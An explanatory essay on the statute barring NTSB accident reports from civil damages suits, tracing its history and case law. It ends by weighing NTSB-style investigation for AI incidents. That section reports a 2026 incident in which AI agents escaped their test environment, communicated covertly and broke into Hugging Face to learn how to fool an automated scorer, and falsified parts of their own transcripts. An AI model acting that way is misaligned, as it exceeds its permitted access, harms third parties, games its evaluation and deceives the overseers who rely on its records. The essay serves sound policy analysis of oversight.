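# The bar on NTSB reports in civil suits as a model for no-blame AI accident investigation

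## What is the bar on NTSB reports, and why did Congress create it?

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent US government agency that investigates transportation accidents. It is best known for investigating plane crashes, but it also covers railroads, highways, pipelines and shipping. After an investigation, the Board states what it considers the "probable cause" of the accident and may recommend changes to prevent another one. A federal statute, 49 U.S.C. § 1154(b), keeps the Board's accident reports out of lawsuits in which victims or their families seek compensation. People who want a similar agency for AI accidents often cite the NTSB as their model. Whether such an agency would need the same rule depends on what the rule does and what problem Congress meant it to solve.

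### The Board and the rule

The Board has wide powers to investigate accidents but very few to act on its findings. Under the NTSB's investigation rules, its investigators may enter an accident site, take possession of wreckage and records, question anyone with relevant knowledge, and issue subpoenas that a federal court will enforce. Except where the authorities suspect a crime, its investigation takes priority over that of any other federal agency. But the Board cannot write safety regulations or fine a manufacturer for a bad design. Those powers belong to regulators such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which may decline to follow the Board's recommendations. To protect the investigation itself, the U.S. Code sets a civil penalty of up to $1,000 a day for breaching certain aviation investigation rules, and a prison term of up to ten years for knowingly concealing or removing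 part of a crashed aircraft.

A probable cause is a conclusion about why an accident happened, not a legal finding of fault, but the two can look much alike in practice. *Federal Accident Investigations* (Rosa, 2018) describes a small plane crash in Mississippi that killed the pilot and his wife. The Board found that the probable cause was the pilot's continued flight into known bad weather, and it listed an air traffic controller's failure to pass on precipitation information as a contributing cause. A jury that read those findings would have a federal agency's answer to most of what it had to decide.

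Section 1154(b) prevents that. It provides that "no part of a report of the Board" on an accident or its investigation "may be admitted into evidence or used in a civil action for damages" over anything the report mentions. "No part" rules out excerpts and quotations as well as the whole document. A "report of the Board" contains the Board's own determinations; NTSB regulations treat investigators' factual reports differently. Admitting a document into evidence means letting a judge or jury consider it as proof. "Used" is broader, and courts have applied the rule to the complaint that opens a lawsuit and to motions before trial. A "civil action for damages" is a suit for money compensation.

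The rule applies only to civil actions for damages, so it does not cover criminal prosecutions or FAA proceedings to suspend a pilot's certificate. Anyone can read the report on the Board's website, including the lawyers on both sides of a lawsuit. Other agencies can still investigate the same accident, and the NTSB's rules allow it to share factual information with them.

The report bar is one part of a broader practice, the no-blame investigation, whose only purpose is to prevent a recurrence. The NTSB's rules describe its investigations as "fact-finding proceedings with no adverse parties", which the Board does not conduct to determine "the rights, liabilities, or blame of any person or entity". Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international civil aviation, sets a similar standard for member countries. Under it, the sole objective of an investigation is prevention,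 and its purpose is not to apportion blame or liability. These provisions define the purpose of an investigation but don't stop a plaintiff's lawyer from using the finished report to assign blame, so preventing that requires a separate rule of evidence.

### A rule borrowed from the railroads

Congress first created this kind of exclusion for railroad accident reports. *An Act Requiring common carriers engaged in interstate commerce* (1901) required every interstate railroad to send a sworn monthly report of its accidents and their causes to the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the federal railroad regulator. A railroad that failed to report faced a fine of up to $100 a day. In exchange, nobody could use the report against that railroad in a suit for damages.

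Nine years later U.S. Congress (1910) gave the ICC power to investigate serious railroad accidents itself, to subpoena witnesses, and to publish reports stating the cause. It extended the exclusion to these government reports and dropped the words "against such railroad", so neither side in a damages suit could rely on the reports. By 1910 the law contained all the main parts of the later aviation rule.

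In the *Air Commerce Act of 1926*, Congress told the Secretary of Commerce to foster air commerce and, for that purpose, to "investigate, record, and make public the causes of accidents". The act gave the Secretary no power to subpoena witnesses to an accident and did not keep the department's findings out of court. It also made the same officials responsible for promoting the industry and investigating its crashes.

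### Publication, then secrecy

The Aeronautics Branch, which handled aviation for the Commerce Department, first published a few full reports on major disasters in 1926 and 1927, naming the airline and giving the probable cause. Officials later told a Washington newspaper that the reports had set off a "storm of protest" from pilots, manufacturers and operators, according to *The "Rock"* (Johnson, 2000), a history of the press's part in the dispute. The Branch stopped publishing individual reports and instead issued statistical tables twice a year, with a percentage for each type of cause.

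The policy came under attack in September 1929, after a Transcontinental Air Transport plane crashed near Mount Taylor, New Mexico. Sam Bratton, a senator from the state, asked for the department's findings. The Secretary offered them only in confidence, and Bratton refused that condition. He also proposed moving oversight of interstate aviation to the ICC, which already published its findings on railroad accidents. The *Washington Post* replied in an editorial that the law protected the ICC when it published its findings, and that Congress should give the Commerce Department the same protection. In October Senator Hiram Bingham, an architect of the 1926 act, introduced a bill to do roughly this. It provided for subpoenas and public reports, and banned the use of the reports in damages suits.

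Officials had two main arguments against publishing the causes of accidents, one of which was about lawsuits. Clarence Young, the Assistant Secretary in charge of aeronautics, said in February 1930 that publication would help lawyers "of the ambulance-chasing type". At a conference in Chicago that year, the Branch's chief lawyer, Elmer Kintz, complained that attorneys were constantly asking for the causes of accidents. Rosa quotes him as saying that if the department agreed, it could do nothing but appear in civil actions "from now until doomsday".

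The other argument was that publicity would discourage witnesses from speaking openly. In *Time*'s report *Protagonist for Silence*, Young pointed out that the department got all its information from "voluntary sources" and could not compel anyone to come forward. Kintz thought pilots would stop talking to investigators for fear of being fired. William MacCracken, Young's predecessor, who had begun the secrecy policy, doubted that even subpoenas would help. He argued that a compelled witness who expected publicity might supply the facts, but that investigators also needed opinions, which people gave freely only in confidence. He also worried that investigators might record a cause as "unknown" if they had to publicly defend blaming a dead pilot.

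The lawyers at the Chicago conference were not persuaded. They noted that coroners released facts about fatal plane crashes without any trouble, and that eyewitnesses were hard to find months after an accident. Kintz suggested that they ask around at the airport. Most newspapers also favored disclosure, and the case for it grew stronger in January 1930, when Central Air Lines employees destroyed the wreckage of a fatal crash. A Commerce Department inspector had given them permission, explaining that "we are trying to sell aviation to the public" and that wreckage made a bad impression.

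Secretary Robert Lamont himself made the admission that most damaged the department's case. According to Johnson, he had acknowledged to a Senate committee that he had told an airline the cause of its accident, while the victims' families had received nothing. Bingham explained that the company needed the information to prevent another crash. That is a reasonable safety argument, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that secrecy was mainly meant to protect witnesses, since a pilot afraid of being fired would worry most about his employer.

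The law partly supported the department. In February 1930 the Attorney General advised that statistical tables substantially complied with the 1926 act. But in May the Senate voted 42 to 23 to demand the causes of all accidents since that act. In June it passed over Bingham's own bill.

The policy broke down after the death of Knute Rockne, the Notre Dame football coach and one of the most famous men in American sport. On March 31, 1931, a Transcontinental and Western Airways Fokker broke up over Kansas, killing Rockne and the seven other people aboard. Within days the department announced that ice had broken a propeller and the vibration had torn off the wing. Five days later it had to withdraw this explanation, because searchers had found the propeller buried beneath the engine. It now said that ice had disabled the pilot's instruments and sent the plane into a dive, and that the wing had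 failed as he pulled out. According to Rosa, investigators then discovered a mechanical defect common to all Fokker F-10A aircraft. The government took the planes out of passenger service without telling the public why.

The crash made silence politically impossible, but Congress took another three years to act, and Bingham had written the main terms seventeen months before Rockne died. Rosa's claim that the crash "singlehandedly" changed how the government investigates accidents therefore seems too strong.

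### The exchange of 1934

Congress settled the matter in June 1934 with *An Act To amend the Air Commerce Act of 1926* (1934), which gave the department the power to hold public hearings, take testimony under oath and subpoena witnesses and documents. If an accident killed or seriously injured someone, the Secretary no longer had discretion and had to publish a statement of the probable cause. For lesser accidents, he could publish one if he thought it in the public interest.

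In return, Congress barred the statement and any report of the investigation or hearing as evidence, and forbade anyone to rely on them "for any purpose in any suit or action" arising from the matters they covered. Rosa, following the aviation historian Nick Komons, calls this a compromise and says it also excluded other evidence that federal investigators had gathered. The act's wording is narrower. It names the statement and the reports, and has no clause barring the wreckage or a witness's own testimony.

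The 1934 rule was broader than today's in another respect. The railroad act of 1910 and Bingham's first draft both covered only suits "for damages", but the 1934 act had no such limit. Read literally, its phrase "any suit or action" could cover a government enforcement case as well as a widow's claim against an airline.

After Senator Bronson Cutting died in a 1935 plane crash, Congress passed the *Civil Aeronautics Act* (1938), which again limited the bar to suits for damages and set up an Air Safety Board to investigate accidents. A 1940 reorganization moved that work to the Civil Aeronautics Board. In *Ritts v. American Overseas Airlines* (1947), a federal judge in New York read the rule as covering only the two boards' reports. Congress kept the rule in section 701(e) of the *Federal Aviation Act of 1958*, and in 1961 a federal court in the Eastern District of New York described its wording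 as "almost identical" to the railroad provision.

The NTSB inherited the rule when Congress created the Board in 1966 as part of the new Department of Transportation. The Independent Safety Board Act of 1974 made the Board fully independent and restated the bar. The present text dates from 1994, when Congress reorganized Title 49 and merged the earlier provisions into section 1154(b). The drafters replaced "suit or action" with "civil action" for consistency with the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, according to the revision notes in the U.S. Code. Amendments in 2000 and 2018 changed the neighboring provisions on cockpit recordings but not the bar on reports.

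### Two reasons that point in different directions

Congress left little explanation of the bar's purpose. The Senate Committee on Commerce's report on the bill, *Amendment to Air Commerce Act of 1926* (1934), is two pages long. In *Admissibility of National Transportation Safety Board Reports in Civil Air Crash Litigation*, Atwood (1987) found little more explanation of the later versions, and quoted a government aviation lawyer who wrote in 1950 that the provision's exact scope and purpose were "the subject of great uncertainty". The best evidence of the purpose is the argument of 1929 and 1930, in which officials tended not to separate two concerns.

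Protecting a young industry is the easier reason to connect to the bar. In Komons's account, as Rosa relates it, plaintiffs would have used published reports to collect damages from airlines and manufacturers, and the suits could have put some of them out of business. Keeping the reports out of court directly addresses at least part of that worry. But the argument depended on the industry being fragile, and Congress kept the rule long after that stopped being true.

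The bar fits the concern about silent witnesses less well. Bingham's best example, from the Senate debate of May 1930, was a fatal crash that investigators could not explain until a friend of the dead pilot told them, in confidence, that the two men had been drinking before the flight. Bingham said the friend would probably have kept quiet if he had known that his words would become public and end up in a lawsuit. A report bar would have helped the friend only a little, because the government could still have published what he said, and a lawyer who learned his name could still have called him to testify. He needed a statement privilege, a rule that keeps what a person tells investigators out of later proceedings.

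The 1934 act dealt with reluctant witnesses mostly through two measures that did not depend on keeping the final report from a jury. It allowed the department to compel their testimony. And if individuals claimed the privilege against self-incrimination but had to testify anyway, the government could not prosecute or penalize them over the matters they described, except for perjury.

The Civil Aeronautics Board nonetheless cited frankness when it defended the bar in *Universal Airline v. Eastern Air Lines*, a 1951 case over a mid-air collision. Atwood sets out the five reasons it gave the court for keeping its investigators off the witness stand. The Board said that confidentiality encouraged people to speak openly, that Congress had told it to investigate for prevention alone, that an investigator's opinion might differ from its final conclusion, that such testimony would in practice sway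 decisions about liability, and that court appearances would take up its experts' time. In Atwood's reading, Congress apparently wanted to keep the Board's reports from replacing the work of judge and jury, and to keep its investigations accurate and unencumbered.

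## What does the bar keep out of court, and what does it let in?

Under the statute, "no part of a report of the Board" may be admitted in a civil suit for damages. For decades, many judges did not read that phrase literally, although its wording left them little to decide. Government investigators were often the only people who had examined the wreckage closely, and a strict reading seemed to deny victims evidence they could not get elsewhere. Most courts now exclude the Board's own report but admit the investigators' factual reports. The hardest disputes arise when the NTSB puts both in one document.

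### How literally to read "no part"

The looser reading comes mainly from the Third Circuit's *Berguido v. Eastern Air Lines* (1963), a federal appeals court decision about a 1955 crash near Jacksonville, Florida, that killed everyone aboard. A treaty capped damages for each passenger at about $8,300 unless the airline had committed "wilful misconduct", so a passenger's widow tried to prove that the pilot had deliberately flown too low. Her experts relied on figures for the plane's speed, angle and rate of descent from the depositions (sworn pretrial testimony) of two Civil Aeronautics Board investigators.

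Eastern argued that the statute barred the figures, but the court disagreed. It described the rule as a compromise between absolute secrecy, which might encourage witnesses to be frank, and giving litigants all the accident information. The court said the rule's "primary thrust" was to exclude reports that expressed the agency's views on probable cause, and a descent angle was not such a view. But it still set aside the widow's verdict and ordered a new trial because the figures were hearsay, meaning a statement made outside court that someone offers as proof of what it asserts. An engineer from Lockheed had made the calculations, and Eastern had no chance to cross-examine him about his assumptions.

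Another appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, followed this approach in *American Airlines v. United States* (1969), a case about a crash near Cincinnati. American objected to a graph of the plane's altitude and a document explaining the flight recorder data. The court preferred to exclude opinions only if they concerned the probable cause or the defendant's negligence. A Connecticut judge had tried in 1964 to exclude all opinion and evaluation from such material, but the Fifth Circuit thought that sorting fact from opinion in this way was too uncertain. As Atwood recounts, the Connecticut judge ended up objecting even to a statement that the cockpit had "suffered extreme impact damage".

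The Ninth Circuit took the strict view in *Benna v. Reeder Flying Service* (1978), a case about a plane crash in Alaska. It held that the statute made the Board's report inadmissible, and it worried that a probable cause finding would put "a government stamp of officiality" on one side's explanation. The jury had deliberated in the courtroom, where the judge had accidentally left the report on his bench, but the verdict stood because the jurors had not looked at it.

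Two trial courts then reached opposite results in major airline cases. In 1989, in lawsuits over a crash at Denver's Stapleton airport, a federal judge in Colorado ruled that the plaintiffs could use most of a Board report, from which they had already removed the probable cause, the executive summary and the recommendations. The judge relied on *Keen v. Detroit Diesel Allison* (1978), in which the Tenth Circuit had approved factual testimony by investigators.

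The other ruling was *In Re Air Crash Disaster at Sioux City, Iowa* (1991), from the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois. United Airlines Flight 232 had lost all hydraulic power and crashed during an emergency landing, killing 112 of the 296 people aboard. General Electric, one of the defendants, asked the court to exclude the whole report, and the judge agreed. She pointed out that *Keen* concerned what investigators could say, not whether a jury could read the Board's report.

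She also explained why removing only the probable cause would accomplish little. The probable cause took up one paragraph of a 123-page report, and in much of the rest the Board weighed competing theories of what had happened. An exception to the hearsay rule lets in "factual findings" from official investigations, and in 1988 the Supreme Court had read that phrase to include opinions and conclusions. If the statute didn't bar the rest of the report, nearly everything the Board thought about the crash could have reached the jury. This is the best argument for the strict reading, because it doesn't depend on the wording alone.

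In *Chiron Corporation v. National Transportation Safety Board* (1999), the D.C. Circuit offered a way to reconcile most of the cases. A fire had destroyed a Federal Express cargo plane, and investigators suspected a DNA synthesizer on board. The machine's owner and manufacturer were taking part in the investigation under the party system, through which the NTSB brings in companies with relevant technical knowledge. Federal Express was suing them, and they feared the Board's report would count against them at trial. They wanted the plane's cargo list so they could look for another cause and persuade the Board to change its report.

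The court called this "an idle concern", since no part of the report could be evidence. It argued that the earlier judges had mislabeled their exhibits and had no need to invent an exception for them, because the documents in *Berguido* and *American Airlines* came from individual investigators and committees and so were never reports "of the Board". This explains the older appeals cases well but not Stapleton, where the plaintiffs had offered the Board's own report. *Chiron* was also a dispute about access to a cargo list, not about an exhibit in a damages trial, and the court had other grounds for dismissing the case. Still, the court's reading fits both the statute and the NTSB's regulations.

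### Two kinds of report

The NTSB itself drew the distinction in a 1975 regulation, now 49 CFR 835.2. A "Board accident report", which the bar covers, contains the Board's determinations. A "factual accident report" contains the results of an investigator's work. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) provides that the Board "does not object to" the use of a factual accident report in litigation and that no statute bars it. The same is true of the factual reports that the heads of specialist groups write in a major investigation, on subjects such as engines or weather.

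A factual report can give a lawyer most of what they need. Atwood's list of typical contents includes the investigator's narrative, witness statements, photographs, a map of the wreckage, weather records and laboratory reports on failed parts. The federal trial court in Manhattan (S.D.N.Y.) also held in *Ritts* that litigants could still use the testimony of someone the Board had questioned.

The ordinary rules of evidence still apply to all of this. In *Snider v. Sterling Airways* (2017), a case about a fatal Cessna crash in Pennsylvania, the judge admitted an engine analysis and other material that was "exclusively factual in nature", as Rosa reports, but excluded the investigators' opinions and any inadmissible hearsay. He also excluded a report by the US Forest Service, which had lost two employees in the crash, although no statute like the NTSB's protected that report. Other judges have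 refused to sort through NTSB reports. In *John McShain v. Cessna* (1977), a plaintiff offered thirty reports to show that Cessna landing gear had failed before. The trial judge excluded them all, and the Third Circuit agreed that he did not have to pick out the admissible parts.

Investigators can testify, within limits. In the 1951 *Universal Airline* case, the D.C. Circuit allowed a court to compel an investigator's testimony, partly because nobody else had been able to examine the wreckage. Under the NTSB's current rules, its employees give factual evidence, normally by deposition, and decline to give opinions on the cause. They can refresh their memories from their own factual reports but cannot use the Board's report. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) also requires them to get the General Counsel's approval before testifying and notes that a factual report may contain conclusions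 they cannot repeat as witnesses.

A lawyer can use an investigator's factual testimony to suggest what caused a crash without asking for an opinion on it. In *Murphy v. Colorado Aviation* (1978), a former investigator told the jury that the pilot knew about the weather and lacked the rating to fly in it. He also said that a safe alternative route existed and that he had found no sign of a malfunction. He never said that the pilot's negligence caused the crash, and a Colorado appeals court found no violation. In *Keen*, an investigator testified that the aircraft was working normally at high power when it hit the ground. The engine's manufacturer was blaming the pilot's health, so ruling out the engine left the jury with few other explanations.

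### Attempts to get around the bar

Some lawyers have tried to use the Board's conclusions without naming their source. In *Knous v. United States* (2013), a suit over the Mississippi crash that the Board partly blamed on an air traffic controller, the complaint cited the Board's findings and linked to its report. When the government objected, the plaintiffs offered to remove the agency's name from the allegations. The judge refused, writing that "passive voice may obscure who made the determination" but did not change where it came from. After a trial without a jury, the court found that the controller had acted reasonably and that the government was not at fault. The case is a rare example of a court and the Board reaching different conclusions about the same crash.

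Litigants have a better chance of getting the NTSB's conclusions into court through expert witnesses. The federal rules let experts base opinions on material that the jury could not see, if others in their field would reasonably rely on it. In *Mullan v. Quickie Aircraft* (1986), the Tenth Circuit allowed testimony from an expert who had read the NTSB's material and agreed with its conclusions, and it would not assume that he had copied them. The Eighth Circuit went further in *Monger v. Cessna* (1987). It let an engine manufacturer's representative who had worked closely with the NTSB on its investigation testify about the probable cause, because he had never been an NTSB employee. Atwood concluded that such decisions amounted to a "total annulment" of the statute, since a litigant only needed to find an expert who would read the report and agree with it.

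That was a fair complaint in 1987, but some later judges have been stricter. In *Credle v. Smith & Smith* (2013), six fishermen died when their boat sank off New Jersey, and the families' expert drew on a 14-page NTSB report that included the probable cause. The court barred him from telling the jury any facts or conclusions based on it, and the case settled soon afterward. A federal judge in Washington State took the same approach in *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Technology* (2022), striking both a Board report and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it. Under these rulings, an expert can still reach the same conclusion as the Board, but only by examining the wreckage, data and factual reports independently, which costs money.

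The NTSB has made it harder to tell what the bar covers by publishing combined "final reports", with the facts and the probable cause in one document. In *LeBlanc v. Panther Helicopters* (2018), Rolls-Royce attached one of these to a motion seeking another defendant's cell phone records. The probable cause was on page two, and the other ten pages contained what the NTSB would once have published as a separate factual report. The judge struck the whole document and the quotations from it.

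An Alaska judge took a different approach in *Specter v. Texas Turbine Conversions* (2020), which Armstrong (2024) describes in *The Admissibility of Factual Portions of NTSB Reports in Air Crash Litigation*. The Board had blamed the pilot for taking off in the dark in an overloaded plane, so the plaintiffs wanted its report excluded and the defendants wanted it admitted. The judge excluded the analysis and the probable cause but allowed the "Factual Information" section, because the parties might have had no other source for some of it. He also provisionally allowed the NTSB's separate studies of the plane's weight and performance, though the plaintiffs could object again at trial.

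*Specter* and *Olympic Air* both came from trial courts in the Ninth Circuit, which read the bar strictly in *Benna*. The two rulings are partly compatible, because the disputed passage in *Olympic Air* went beyond plain fact by asserting that proper inspections would have caught the damage in time. But admitting one section of a Board report is hard to reconcile with the words "no part". The law firm Schnader's note *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* points out that excluding a combined report entirely can make useful facts unavailable. Armstrong, an aviation lawyer, thinks courts should admit relevant factual data even from Board reports. It would be simpler for the NTSB to publish factual reports and Board reports separately every time.

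The bar also depends on someone invoking it. Rosa found several recent cases where lawyers used a probable cause finding and nobody mentioned the statute. In *Wetherilt v. Moore*, an Arizona case about a homebuilt aircraft, the defendant objected to the NTSB report as hearsay but apparently never cited section 1154(b). The court let an expert tell the jury that he agreed with the Board. In *Elmore v. Dixie Pipeline* (2017), a Mississippi court excluded an expert because his conclusions differed from the NTSB's, nearly the opposite of what Congress intended. A timely objection can matter a great deal. CSH Law's *What Information From an NTSB Report Is Admissible Evidence in Court* cites *Davis v. Cessna*, in which an Arizona appeals court overturned a verdict because the jury had heard the Board's finding of pilot error.

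### What remains available

On January 29, 2025, an American Airlines jet and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. The investigation illustrates how much material lies outside the Board's final report. According to the NTSB (2026), it took a year and produced 74 findings, 50 recommendations and more than 19,000 pages of evidence in the public docket, where the agency publishes the factual reports, interviews and data from each investigation. In a damages suit, the statute excludes the Board's final report but not the investigators' factual reports in the docket, although a judge could still reject particular pages as hearsay or opinion.

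In its investigation of the collision, the NTSB ran a simulation which indicated that a cockpit traffic display with audible alerts would have warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before impact. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether that finding is fact or analysis. But an expert with the flight data could run a similar simulation, and section 1154(b) would not exclude the expert's result.

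Litigants may have to wait for this material. NTSB rules restrict what participants in an investigation can release while it is under way. In *Caves v. Beechcraft* (2016), a court relied on those rules in refusing to make the manufacturer hand over draft reports and its communications with the agency. After the cargo ship *El Faro* sank in 2015 with 33 crew members, the ship's operator gave material to investigators, and the NTSB at first objected to the operator giving the same material to the families' lawyers. The agency relented after one of the lawyers spoke to its chairman, and the operator could then hand over the material under a court order limiting its use. The families settled their death claims months before the final reports came out.

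Section 1154(a) sets a separate rule for cockpit recordings. In discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side can compel the other to hand over documents and testimony, a party ordinarily cannot get the recording or any unpublished part of the transcript. A judge can make an exception after reviewing the material privately, if the published transcript is not enough for a fair trial. The court must then restrict who sees or hears the material, and keep it under seal if it becomes evidence. The published transcript is often substantial, because the U.S. Code's *Disclosure, availability, and use of information* requires the Board to release any part it considers relevant to the accident.

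Suppose a charter plane's engine fails after takeoff and the crash kills a passenger. The NTSB decides that the probable cause was a mechanic's failure to replace a cracked fuel line, and the passenger's widow sues the maintenance company.

| Evidence | Status | What the widow's lawyer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Board's probable cause | Barred | Read it to prepare the case, but not cite it in court |
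| Investigator's factual report | Usable | Show that the line had a crack, subject to the rules on hearsay and opinion |
| Investigator's deposition | Limited | Ask what the investigator saw, but not what caused the crash |
| Cockpit recording | Limited | Use the published transcript, and ask the judge for more if a fair trial requires it |
| Maintenance records | Usable | Get them from the company through discovery |
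| Independent expert's opinion | Limited | Present the expert's own analysis of the evidence, but not the Board's conclusion |

The widow's lawyer could prove that the line was cracked and that the mechanic had inspected it, and could call an expert to testify that the crack stopped the engine. The jury would not learn that the NTSB had reached the same conclusion. That could matter if the experts disagreed, but the bar would not keep out the cracked line or the company's paperwork.

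### Two comparable statutes

Congress gave the Coast Guard's reports on marine casualties stronger protection than the NTSB's. The statute, 46 U.S.C. § 6308, expressly covers findings of fact as well as opinions and conclusions. It also protects the reports from discovery and applies to some administrative proceedings, while section 1154(b) covers only damages suits. But section 6308 lacks the NTSB rule's separate ban on a report being "used".

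That difference had little effect in the litigation over the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* explosion and oil spill. The Coast Guard and the Interior Department had investigated together and heard more than eighty witnesses and experts in public. Early in the case, the parties agreed not to use the Coast Guard's report or any material from its investigation. The judge later extended the protection to Interior's volume of the report and struck expert reports that relied substantially on the investigation. As a result, the transcripts and videos of the hearings were not used in the depositions or the trial. Under the NTSB's rules, a litigant would have had a much better chance of using the factual material.

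The Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial chemical accidents, has a rule closer to the NTSB's. Under 42 U.S.C. § 7412(r)(6)(G), litigants in damages suits cannot use its conclusions, findings or recommendations, as evidence or otherwise. The wording is narrower than the NTSB rule's "no part of a report", so a lawyer could argue that a purely descriptive passage in the board's final report, such as a diagram of the plant, is admissible. But it may also be wider, because it would cover a conclusion or recommendation that the board published outside a report.

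## What do proposals for AI incident investigation take from the NTSB?

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack it. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, five days before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. The breach quickly became the main example for people who want an AI counterpart to the NTSB, partly because of how outsiders came to examine it.

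### An investigation by invitation

OpenAI investigated the breach itself. According to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company brought in advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its main findings. It also agreed to a separate review by three outside researchers: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), details the terms of their access.

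They reached an agreement with OpenAI on July 29 and published their report on August 26, after six days of work at the company's offices. The plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data. They took no payment. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning and a copy of the messages the agents had sent one another. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the main model involved or search the company's systems themselves, so they had to ask for whatever else they needed.

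OpenAI also chose the period under review, June 26 to July 13, and could remove nonpublic information from the report. The two sides agreed on seven questions about how the agents had behaved, one of them at OpenAI's request. Those questions did not cover whether the company's safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion had gone, or whether OpenAI's own investigation and repairs were adequate. A plaintiff's lawyer or an accident investigator would probably start with these omitted issues.

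After OpenAI's announcement, METR urged AI companies to log such incidents and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation, The Decoder reported. The review at OpenAI did not cover whether the behavior was part of a pattern or how it had arisen in training, both of which METR had included in an earlier outline for these investigations.

Even so, the outside researchers changed the explanation of the attack. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. According to early accounts, the agents were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, often because their tasks could not be solved in the intended way. This matters for prevention because locking up the answers would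 not have removed that motive.

The review also had problems with its evidence. Some agents had experimented with falsifying their own transcripts, and the researchers found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts. The researchers relied heavily on an OpenAI model to get through so much material, but that model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

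Some evidence from before the attack was lost. Agents had been leaving one another messages in June, and on July 4 their activity caused an outage. While fixing the problem, OpenAI replaced the affected system on July 6, which by its own account erased the messages there. A duty to preserve evidence, like the one that protects aircraft wreckage, would have saved those messages only if it covered near misses as well as serious accidents.

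Under the NTSB's party system, a manufacturer joins an investigation that the government runs. In this case, the manufacturer ran the investigation and could remove the outsiders who had joined it at any time.

### A federal investigator with subpoena power

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organization, objected mainly to that dependence. In a *Guardian* article in September 2026, they wrote that as far as they knew, the only people to examine the breach had done so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement, and several state attorneys general had shown interest, but no agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts and OpenAI's conduct.

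Their proposal, quoted at length in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, is for a federal body with its own experts and the power to compel documents and testimony. They model it on the NTSB, citing its subpoenas, its outside specialists and the duty of aircraft operators to preserve wreckage and records. Investigations would open only after defined triggers and cover only the incident. One agency would take priority, so that a company would not face several investigations at once. Arnold has also argued for mandatory reporting, saying in a statement published by LawAI that voluntary reports "have proven insufficient".

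Investigative priority could be harder to arrange for AI than for aviation. The NTSB's statute requires the Board to give priority to the FBI if the Attorney General determines that an intentional criminal act may have caused an accident. Few plane crashes meet that test, but an AI incident might involve a system breaking into another company's computers, which is a crime when a person does it deliberately. An AI agency could therefore end up arguing with prosecutors over who investigates first in the cases it was created to handle. The same statute lets other agencies take part in an NTSB investigation but not in the Board's decision on probable cause, and an AI agency could copy that form of independence more easily.

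The quoted passages do not mention barring investigation reports from civil suits. Arnold and Llerena say that "certain confidential information can receive statutory protection", which might cover trade secrets or security details. But protecting information from publication is almost the reverse of section 1154(b), which restricts the use of a public Board report in court.

If Congress created a federal AI investigator without barring its reports from civil suits, a plaintiff would find it easier to show a jury the agency's conclusions than those of the METR and Redwood researchers. The hearsay exception for official findings, which came up in the Sioux City case, does not cover a private report like the one by Wijk and colleagues. A judge could still exclude agency findings that seemed untrustworthy, but a developer would have less protection than Boeing or United Airlines has after a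 crash.

### Safe harbors

In *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance research group GovAI, Zaheed Kara puts more emphasis on encouraging companies to come forward. He suggests that governments pilot "safe harbor arrangements" to get candid early reports. He also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, rules on what data developers must preserve, and follow-up to make sure that developers fix the failures and other companies learn from them.

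This goes further than Arnold and Llerena on legal protection, but "safe harbor" can mean several things. It might protect a company from a regulator's fines for late or incomplete safety measures, from damages suits over the incident, or only from claims that arise because the company filed a report. The brief's published summary does not specify which. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 IAPS paper by Kolt and co-authors, had already suggested protecting companies from liability "arising from participation in the reporting framework".

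Suppose Hugging Face sued OpenAI for the cost of cleaning up after the attack. With a report bar, the suit would go ahead, but Hugging Face couldn't use the investigators' conclusions as evidence. It could still get OpenAI's records through discovery and hire its own expert to explain them. With a full liability safe harbor, it might have no claim if OpenAI had reported promptly and met the other conditions. In that case, Hugging Face would have to pay for the cleanup itself to encourage companies to report, whereas the NTSB rule has never stopped passengers' families from suing.

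### Confidential sharing within the industry

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would not involve the government. Companies would confidentially report AI security incidents and near misses to SAFE, which would analyze them for recurring failures and publish guidance. The Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group whose members include Nvidia, Cisco and Hugging Face, drafted the plan, and the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) opened it for comment on August 4. The plan calls for analysis "focused on learning rather than blame" and an independent governing body that no single vendor controls.

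Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) put the alliance at more than 120 organizations and reported that participants would have to disclose certain mishaps and preserve detailed records of them. TinyFish, a company that makes web-browsing agents, listed the deadlines in a commentary on the draft:

- Immediately: tell the affected organization
- Within 72 hours: tell customers whose data was exposed
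- Within four business days: file a confidential report
- Within 30 days: publish preliminary findings
- Within 90 days: report on repairs

Nvidia later stepped back from its leading role and the alliance moved to the Linux Foundation, according to Techzine.

SAFE takes the NTSB's no-blame purpose but not its legal powers or protection. TinyFish's commentary notes that the draft offers no safe harbor or immunity from enforcement, and its drafters say that SAFE would respect existing legal obligations. Companies can promise one another confidentiality, but that promise does not bind a court, so a plaintiff who learned of a report could ask a judge to order the company or SAFE to produce it. The drafters cite NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation as an example, but people who report to NASA can also get a government waiver of certain penalties, which no industry group can grant.

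### Bills in Congress

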